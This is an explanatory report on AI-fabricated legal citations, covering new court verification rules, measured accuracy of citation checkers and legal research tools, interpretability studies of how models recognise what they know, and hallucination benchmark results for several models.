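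The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted its rule on 20 November. Lawyers and self-represented parties who use AI must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation, so they can't satisfy the rule by running a program. From the start of 2027, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document or dismiss the appeal if a party violates the rule, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that the September proposal also covered the reliability of the legal analysis, which comes close to requiring a check that the cited authorities support the argument.

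Some lawyers think such rules are unnecessary. The Fifth Circuit dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers told it that the existing rules were enough. Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, calls fake citations a competency problem and would rather see courts penalise negligent lawyers under the old rules. She is largely right about the law, and New York's order rests on the same premise. The Tenth Circuit's clerk also accepted that the duty already existed, but told Reuters that the court kept receiving AI-assisted filings that ignored it. An explicit rule may be most useful to people without lawyers, who are less likely to know they have this duty. The federal court for eastern Texas had required only self-represented parties to verify AI output, but in October 2025 it revised the rule to cover lawyers too, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District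 of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

Lawyers cannot easily pass the duty of checking to a colleague. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that a local lawyer had broken professional rules, even though he said he had received the brief at the last minute. The local lawyer accepted responsibility, and only the two other lawyers were fined.

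### How accurate automatic checkers are

Companies now sell software that does part of this checking. Clearbrief, an add-in for Microsoft Word, produces a report on every legal and factual citation in a document. LawSites' *Clearbrief launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes the report as an audit trail for the partner who signs the document. The report shows that the firm ran a check, but its value depends on how many errors the check misses. The detailed measurements of missed errors come from research systems.

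Liu and colleagues at Princeton, who also tested the free ChatGPT models, took excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 case summaries written by language models. The full set had 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false. They then gave five models search tools and let them investigate step by step.

GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, taking an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. The best system reliably detected nonexistent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. The figure for holdings may overstate its accuracy, because 258 of the 300 model-written summaries were false, and a checker that flags errors readily will do well on such material. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines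 the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its warnings were right, even though a quarter of the citations in the test were false.

Verma tested support more directly by giving each model the text of the cited page, or of the whole document where the citation named no page. The models therefore had nothing to search for and only had to judge whether the text backed the claim. Verma left some citations intact and corrupted others by substituting an unrelated case, a different case cited nearby in the same document, or a different page of the correct case. These are results for four of the fourteen model set-ups, on citations from court opinions:

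| Model | Unrelated case caught | Nearby case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The models tended to accept a wrong page because it discussed the right topic. Telling them to check whether the cited page supported the claim raised detection by 10 to 28 percentage points on these opinions, but also caused more false alarms. On legal briefs they caught more of the wrong pages, from 52% to 83%.

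A wrong page in the right case is a fairly mild error, and sometimes the substituted page may have supported the claim too. The analysts' judgements matched Verma's labels for only 84% to 88% of the citations they checked, so no model could be expected to score 100%. The nearby-case column probably better shows how checkers would handle a real case cited for the wrong point. Across all fourteen set-ups, the models missed 7% to 26% of the nearby-case errors.

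### Research tools that retrieve cases first

Another way to use a database is to consult it before the model writes. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for material relevant to the question and gives both to the model. The model can then copy the volume number for an obscure case from the retrieved text. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" on this basis.

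In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims on three products, Lexis+ AI and two from Thomson Reuters. They used 202 legal questions, copying 40 from existing question sets and writing or adapting the rest. The set included bar exam problems and questions about disagreements between courts and recent changes in the law, and some questions had false premises. The team registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not pick them after seeing the answers. They entered each question by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. A separate grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample.

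The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. A refusal, or a correct answer without a source, counted as incomplete. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
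| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

In the fourth column, Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it gave so few complete answers. All three tools did better than GPT-4 without a database. These rates are for whole answers, often hundreds of words long, so they aren't comparable to the share of individual citations that a chatbot invents. The questions were also deliberately hard, so lawyers' everyday error rates may have been lower.

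Most of the examples that Magesh and colleagues print would pass a check that the cited source exists. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge. Westlaw's tool presented a position that a court had attributed to the defendant as the court's own. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which a state court has no power to do. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often when it had retrieved relevant documents. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, possibly because the software suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law. Readers then have no citation to check for the claims most likely to be false.

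These results are for 2024 tools. LexisNexis released a second version before the team had finished the paper, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* advises caution in applying the results to 2026 products. There is less evidence on later versions. The same article cites *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief shows that such errors still happen, but not how often. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026) described a test of CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks, in which lawyers preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. This was the vendor's own test and it measured preference rather than errors, so its result cannot replace the earlier error rates of 17% to 33%.

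Marketing has become more careful. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) notes that LexisNexis now speaks of minimising hallucinations. One lawyer had quoted the original promise to a court to explain why he had relied on the product, and was fined $3,500.

### The arithmetic for a company that deploys a model

Suppose a company's drafting tool fabricates 1% of its citations, and a typical brief has 20. If the errors are independent, 18% of briefs contain at least one fabrication (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). If the company cuts the rate to 0.1%, the share of affected briefs falls to 2%. Liu and colleagues measured higher rates for free versions of ChatGPT. At the lowest, 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, 22% of such briefs would contain a fabrication. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the share would be 74%.

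The improvement from 1% to 0.1% also makes checking less rewarding. A person has to check 100 citations on average to find one fabrication at the higher rate, and 1,000 at the lower rate. A lawyer who files one 20-citation brief a week would find a fabrication about every five weeks at the higher rate and about once a year at the lower rate. After eleven months without finding one, she has little reason from her own experience to expect one in the next brief.

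If people then stop checking, the improvement can disappear. If nine out of ten lawyers check every citation from the first tool and correct whatever they find, fabrications survive in a tenth of the affected briefs, or 1.8% of all briefs. If the better tool leads all of them to stop checking, 2% of briefs reach the court with a fabrication.

Finding each fabrication also costs more as fabrications become rarer. For illustration, suppose that checking a citation takes three minutes and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Finding one fabrication then takes an average of five hours and costs $1,500 if 1% of citations are fabricated, or 50 hours and $15,000 if 0.1% are. The median penalty for American lawyers in Vaquill AI's count was $3,000. A lawyer who considered only the likely fine might rationally stop checking at 0.1%, although she would be ignoring her client's interests and her own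 reputation.

Software keeps checking however rarely it finds an error, and looking up a case name and number costs very little, so a deployer has good reason to automate that check at any error rate. There is less reason to automate the check that a cited page supports the claim, because false alarms far outnumber correct warnings when errors are rare. If ten of 1,000 citations had the wrong page, then at the rates in Verma's table, GPT-5.4 would catch six and wrongly flag about 130 valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about four and wrongly flag about 41. With either model, more than nine warnings in ten would be false, and a human would have to read the cited page to check each one.

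Lawyers also have more citations to check. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and chose less-cited cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. Lawyers are less likely to already know the less-cited cases.

### Time, access and claims without a register

Magesh and colleagues object that a lawyer who verifies every statement by hand loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. The loss depends on how she checks. Thomson Reuters estimated that its test tasks would take a lawyer six hours on average, and its tool finished each in under eight minutes. Looking up 20 citations at three minutes each would take an hour, so she would still save most of the time. Reading 20 opinions at 20 minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes, more than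 the tool saved. A conscientious lawyer would have read the important cases anyway, so not all of this reading is extra work caused by using AI. But lawyers caught with fake citations have told courts that they lacked the time to check, and opponents, clerks and judges then have to do the checking.

The rules in Florida, Connecticut and the Tenth Circuit also apply to people without lawyers. These people usually have no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, and many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Free databases cover many published decisions, so someone who knows to look can often confirm that a case exists. They are less helpful for decisions that a brief identifies only by a Westlaw number. Liu and colleagues used both Westlaw and the free CourtListener to verify their results, and their automatic checker sometimes failed because page numbers were not freely available. They recommend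 wider public access to legal data, which would help both human and automatic checkers.

Many claims have no register to check them against. A court decision has a unique citation in a published series, but a story about a former prime minister falling into a pond has no equivalent. Even in law, looking up citations does not catch every error. Westlaw's tool stated that *Reid v. Fargo* did not mention another decision, *The Hesper*, although *Reid* relied on it. A reader can disprove that only by reading the *Reid* opinion. Similarly, if a brief omits the leading case against its argument, every citation in it can pass all three checks and the judge will still get a false picture of the law.

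### Knowing when to search

A model with a search engine could look up many of these unregistered facts. Yona and colleagues agree that such a model doesn't have to store every fact, but argue that search creates a problem of control. The model has to decide when to search, when it has found enough, and what to believe if a source conflicts with what it learned in training. If it cannot tell when it is unsure, it will search for things it already knows and fail to search for things it doesn't. Tests that score only the final answer hide this weakness, since a model can reach the right answer through a lucky search.

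Checking citations does not depend on the model's self-knowledge, because software can recognise a citation by its format and look up every one, however confident the model was. The argument is stronger for ordinary sentences, which have no distinctive format and are too numerous to research one by one.

Search reduces the harm from poor self-knowledge, even when the model decides what to look up. Suppose the model in the simulation by Yona and colleagues searched for the 590 answers that it would otherwise withhold, and every search succeeded. It would correct 200 errors and lose no right answers, though 390 of the searches would be unnecessary. The other 50 errors, in which it was most confident, would remain because it would not look them up.

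Searches do not always succeed, so a model has to weigh retrieved text against what it learned in training. In a trial question before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the legal standard for abortion restrictions. The tool relied on a real decision that described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A model that had learned of the overruling in training might have caught the error if it had given that training enough weight. A model may also make the opposite error, ignoring a retrieved document that states an exception because it saw the general rule so often in training.

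However, self-knowledge would not always be enough for a model to choose between sources. A research tool that retrieved *Varghese* from Westlaw in the days after Castel's order would have found a matching name, citation and full opinion. A model that correctly recognised it had no knowledge of the case would have had good reason to defer to the database. The warning was in the source itself. The opinion was attached to an order punishing the lawyers who had cited it, and the judge's copy had a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it as legal authority.

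## What models represent internally about what they know

To defer to a database on a case it doesn't know, a model needs some internal signal that the knowledge is missing. Researchers can look for this signal directly in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes at each token. Anyone with access to the model can record these numbers, train a probe on them, or change them and see how the answer is affected.

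In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters could tell which questions they answer correctly. In one test, the model proposed an answer, then judged whether it was true. The probability it gave to "True" separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. In another test, the researchers trained a model to predict, before it tried a question, whether it would get it right. After training on trivia, the model could partly tell which arithmetic and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities on those questions were badly calibrated.

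A model that predicts its own failures may only have learned which questions are hard in general, a problem that Kadavath and colleagues noticed and that still affects this research. To check, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge beyond knowing which questions are hard. Moran and Whiting's later comparison of 20 models found almost no such self-knowledge.

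### Patterns for known and unknown names

A model might register whether it recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested this on small Gemma models, using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

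The researchers then analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each list of numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set. Many of these patterns respond to one recognisable thing. Across all four types, some responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. One of the patterns for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

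The researchers altered these patterns to test whether the model uses them. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B, which normally declined some of them. Adding the unknown-name pattern to the model's activations made it decline nearly all of them, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that pattern from the model's weights made it decline far fewer of the 100 questions. Adding the known-name pattern reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

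Part of the effect seems to come through recall. Some of the network's components, called attention heads, carry facts about a name forward to the point where the model answers. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name pattern made them attend less, even to known names.

These interventions are strong, since the added pattern was about twice the size of the activations themselves. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the experiment shows that the patterns can control whether a model answers, which a probe alone could not establish.

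Ferrando and colleagues found these patterns in the base model, before any assistant training, and they also affected whether the assistant refused to answer. Pretraining apparently produced a signal of unfamiliarity, and post-training taught the model to respond to it with "I don't know". This supports Kalai and colleagues, whose remedy depends on the model having such a signal for training to use.

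Internal patterns separate right answers from wrong ones less clearly than they separate known names from unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for patterns that distinguished right from wrong answers among the questions that a small Gemma model did try to answer. The best had an AUROC of 0.73, near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues collected. In ordinary text it responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent unknown information in general. Right and wrong answers may be harder to separate partly because the comparison of names left out those about which the model got one fact right and the others wrong. Such names are neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, and many errors presumably concern them.

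### A default refusal, and what switches it off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing the features in the original model.

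They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known sports figure, and when Haiku simply continued a text about him, without the format of a conversation, it wrote "Pickleball". As an assistant it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of him. It answered the same question about Michael Jordan with "Basketball". The difference came about in these steps:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Declining is therefore the default.
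2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

Batkin's name does not trigger the third step, so the default stays active. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Haiku said that Batkin played a sport, in some answers chess. When they inhibited those features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

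The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku responded that it could not confidently name one.

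With Karpathy's name, several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The familiar name seems to have suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this kind of error a "misfire". Once the refusal is suppressed, the model writes a plausible answer, such as a famous deep-learning paper for a deep-learning researcher.

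Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the names in the question. The Karpathy error suggests that it is a guess. Guessing from a name's familiarity works most of the time, because a person whose name appears often in text usually has many facts written about them. It fails when the name is familiar but the requested detail rarely appears.

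The tracing is also incomplete. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published successful examples. To change Haiku's answers, they had to alter the features by amounts that were large compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although the simple version of the account predicts that it would be.

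### Familiar parties, unknown page numbers

Lindsey and colleagues traced this mechanism with academic papers, not court cases, so applying it to case law is an inference. If something similar happens there, a familiar party's name could have the same effect as Karpathy's name. The invented cases in *Mata* had defendants such as United Airlines and China Southern Airlines. These names appear very often in training data, as does the Montreal Convention, and that familiarity could suppress a refusal even though no text ever described the case.

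The same would apply to a real case with a well-known name. A model might recognise the parties and start to answer without having reliable information about the volume and page, as often happened with academic references in Niimi's experiment.

The idea that familiar names suppress a model's default of declining to answer could be tested by asking about two groups of equally obscure cases, only one of which has famous companies as parties. The model should decline less often and invent more for that group. If the rates were the same in both groups, familiarity with the parties would not be the explanation. ChatGPT in early 2023 may not have had this default, since it was a different model with different training.

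### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Name recognition may be a crude signal that training could improve. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different topics than the training questions, such as ophthalmology for medicine.

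Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, predictions from a probe on the last layer correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Some of this rise may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of the model's words, rather than from the training.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained predictions followed. They measured accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave to the right option. They measured output consistency by how far the model concentrated its probability on one option, right or wrong:

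consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is largest when the probabilities are all equal. The measure runs from 0, for equal probabilities, to 1, for complete certainty. The table shows its value for three invented examples with four options each.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
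| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The first and third rows have the same consistency, so a model that would choose the same wrong option nearly every time looks just as sure as one that would nearly always choose the right option. Yax and colleagues explain that a model has no direct access to the truth, only to what it learned in training, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

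Their models behaved largely in this way. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on some medical topics and predicted its accuracy on others, its predictions correlated with output consistency at 0.94 and with accuracy at 0.81. The relationship with accuracy was U-shaped, with high predictions for questions the model reliably got right and for many it reliably got wrong. Predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions.

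In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.99 and with consistency at 0.84 on calculations similar to those in its training. But when models trained on arithmetic predicted their results in science or medicine, their predictions again followed consistency. In general, the further a question was from the training questions, the more closely the prediction followed consistency.

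Yax and colleagues conclude that training taught the models two things. Early on, the models learned to detect how concentrated their own probabilities are, which they could do on any subject. They also learned how well they did on particular kinds of question. This second kind of knowledge could help them detect confident errors, but only on questions like those they had practised.

The first ability does seem to come from inside the network. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle, well before the output, its predictions still followed consistency but mostly lost their connection with accuracy.

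The models were small, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to save memory. The models also had to choose from a fixed list without reasoning first, which is very different from writing a citation. It is easy to see whether the probability is concentrated when there are four options, but a citation has hundreds of possible volumes and pages. The problem with repeated errors should still apply to citations, because it does not depend on the format.

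Related work suggests that the confidence a model states in words may be an even less reliable sign of whether its answer is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities, after calibration, tracked whether the answer was right.

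### Self-knowledge or shared difficulty

A probe may pick up the general difficulty of a question, as Kadavath and colleagues feared. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared several ways of predicting whether a model would fail on a question, using models of about 7 to 72 billion parameters. A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question did much better, at 0.86 to 0.93.

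A probe can still be useful in a product, because using other models' failures as a warning requires already knowing the right answers. But if other models' results predict a failure better than the model's own activations do, the probe is poor evidence of knowledge about that model in particular. *Knowing Without Naming* acknowledges this limit.

It also found that how researchers ask makes a large difference. The 2022 measure, the probability a model gave to "True" when judging its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. When the model instead wrote a probability from 0 to 100, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.59, close to chance. The written numbers took only 3 to 19 different values, although the prompt told the model to use the full range and avoid round numbers.

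Probes also tend to fail on new kinds of question, as Yona and colleagues point out. Orgad and colleagues, cited in *Not One Belief*, found that signals of truthfulness are concentrated in the words of the answer and transfer poorly between sets of questions. They may transfer poorly because a model represents correctness differently for different tasks. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers on each of three question sets. In two small models, the three differences pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so a probe that measured one would give almost no information about the others. This result agrees with Orgad and colleagues' finding, but the paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its wider claims about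 hidden signals need caution.

### Right answers that the model does not write

A network can also make the opposite error and write a wrong answer when it contains the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often a method scored the right one higher. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a method that reads its activations ranks more pairs correctly than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

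They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The next table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it "True" | Probe's score |
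|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma usually wrote "BMW", and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet the probe ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones. Across the study, the probe outperformed the best output-based method by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model had never written it.

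Extracting this knowledge is harder. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but someone would have to supply that answer whenever the model had not sampled it. For a court case, that would mean taking candidate citations from a database, which a lawyer could use to look the case up directly.

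Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is not very hidden. They asked a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, which half did. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

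But the model's output already contained most of this information. "Yes" had a larger lead over "no" when the conclusion was valid, and that lead alone scored 0.89. The lead was always positive, so the model always answered "yes". Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without using the activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output shrank to 0.008.

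Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, which do not change when a cut-off moves, so a badly placed cut-off cannot explain their results. A bigger problem for them is Villuri and colleagues' finding that ten simple features of the visible text did as well as a probe or better when models wrote their own answers. The probe in *Inside-Out* was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four kinds as the test questions, so it might partly have learned what right answers to such questions look like. Hidden knowledge probably exists, since the probe found right answers that the model almost never writes, but the 40% gap may overstate how much there is.

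### Errors made with high confidence

Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly on all six attempts and asked them again after an irrelevant introduction, such as a message from a child who wants help with a big school project. Some of the answers were now wrong.

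They measured the model's certainty in each answer in three ways, including the probability of its first token and the spread of meanings across repeated answers. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors scored above the cut-off, so a system that withheld uncertain answers would have let them through. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models and measures.

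Assistant training made the problem worse in Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. About 20% of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version, while about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 in the assistant version. Certainty was also at least as high for the errors of Gemma 2 27B as for those of the smaller 9B version.

Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under two different introductions and found the same questions in both sets far more often than chance would predict, so random noise does not explain the result. For Llama on trivia questions, the two sets overlapped by 27%, against about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

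These percentages are shares of the errors that models make despite having the right answer, so they don't show how common such errors are among all errors. They also exclude the false beliefs that Yax and colleagues describe, because a model with a false belief would have failed the first six attempts. A model can therefore be confidently wrong either because it learned something false or because it learned the truth and still writes something else.

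### Which false citations a signal could catch

When a model samples the volume number "431" for the invented *Hallworth* case from dozens of equally likely ones, its internal state very probably differs from its state when it writes "347" for *Brown*. The models that Yax and colleagues trained could detect this kind of difference even on unfamiliar subjects. A warning based on this difference should catch many invented volume and page numbers, including some that follow a familiar name.

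A model that declines by default unless it recognizes a name, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, should decline when a user asks about a legal case whose parties appear nowhere in its training text. This default gives little protection against fabrication when the parties are famous, and perhaps none when the user names no case and asks only for legal authority on a familiar subject.

Neither signal would catch a wrong citation that the model produces with high confidence. The Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* twice, in 1954 on whether segregated schools were lawful and in 1955 on how to desegregate them. A model asked for the citation to the 1955 decision, 349 U.S. 294, might give the far more common citation to the 1954 decision, 347 U.S. 483, on every attempt. Because the case name is familiar and the answer never changes, everything measurable inside the network could look the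 same as it does for a correct answer.

A model may recall the volume and page of *Brown* correctly and still misstate what the Court held, so a developer would have to measure its confidence in the holding separately from its confidence in the citation. Most of the evidence comes from small open models. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for recognizing what they know than the one found in Haiku.

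## How far newer models and training have closed the gap

Outsiders cannot examine the inner workings of most commercial models, but they can ask a model hard questions and count how often it guesses when it doesn't have the answer. A model that has only learned more facts will still guess at the questions it can't answer, while one that has also learned to recognize those questions will decline them and answer the rest.

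### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Software generated the questions from authoritative sources and used frontier models' results to keep the set difficult. One asks for the 2020 case in which the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries, dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The model has no search tool, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

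Another language model grades the answers. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place, the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The main result is a net score from −100 to 100:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly right answers and abstentions count for nothing either way. This is threshold scoring with a penalty of one point, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The second measure is the hallucination rate:

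hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If a model gets 40 questions in 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 10 and its hallucination rate is 50%, but 43% of the answers it gave are wrong.

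Jackson and colleagues avoided questions about page numbers and publishing details, except in fields that depend on such details, as law depends on statute sections. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence about case citations. They also overstate everyday error rates, because the questions are deliberately hard.

### Ten months on the first version of the test

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) benchmark. The paper reports that all the others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, while Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8.

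Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, mainly through higher accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the model's hallucination rate was 88%. By the end of September 2026, at least three newer models had passed 40. Two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, are in the last two rows below, with results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). GPT-5's net score and all figures for wrong answers and for declined or partly right answers are calculated from the other figures.

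| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% | 42 |

The change from Claude 4.1 Opus to Gemini 3 Pro fits the claim by Yona and colleagues that progress has come mostly from giving models more knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro answered 50% more questions correctly, but it guessed at nearly all the others, so it also gave more wrong answers than Claude.

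The later steps fit this pattern less well. OpenAI's models came to know more and also guessed less often when they lacked the answer. GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra on 19%. Astra's greater knowledge alone would have cut GPT-5's 49% to 30%, and its lower tendency to guess alone would have cut it to 31%, so the two contributed about equally.

On these figures, Google's improvement came entirely from its model declining to answer more often. Argon got slightly fewer questions right than Gemini 3 Pro, but its wrong answers fell from about 41% of the questions to 8%. Yona and colleagues wrote in May 2026, before Argon or Astra appeared.

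Argon and Astra had almost the same net score, but Astra answered 13 more questions per 100 correctly and gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Anyone choosing a model by net score alone would miss this difference.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 on the current version

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy and those it had published, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or mistaken. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test now consists of 3,000 private questions.

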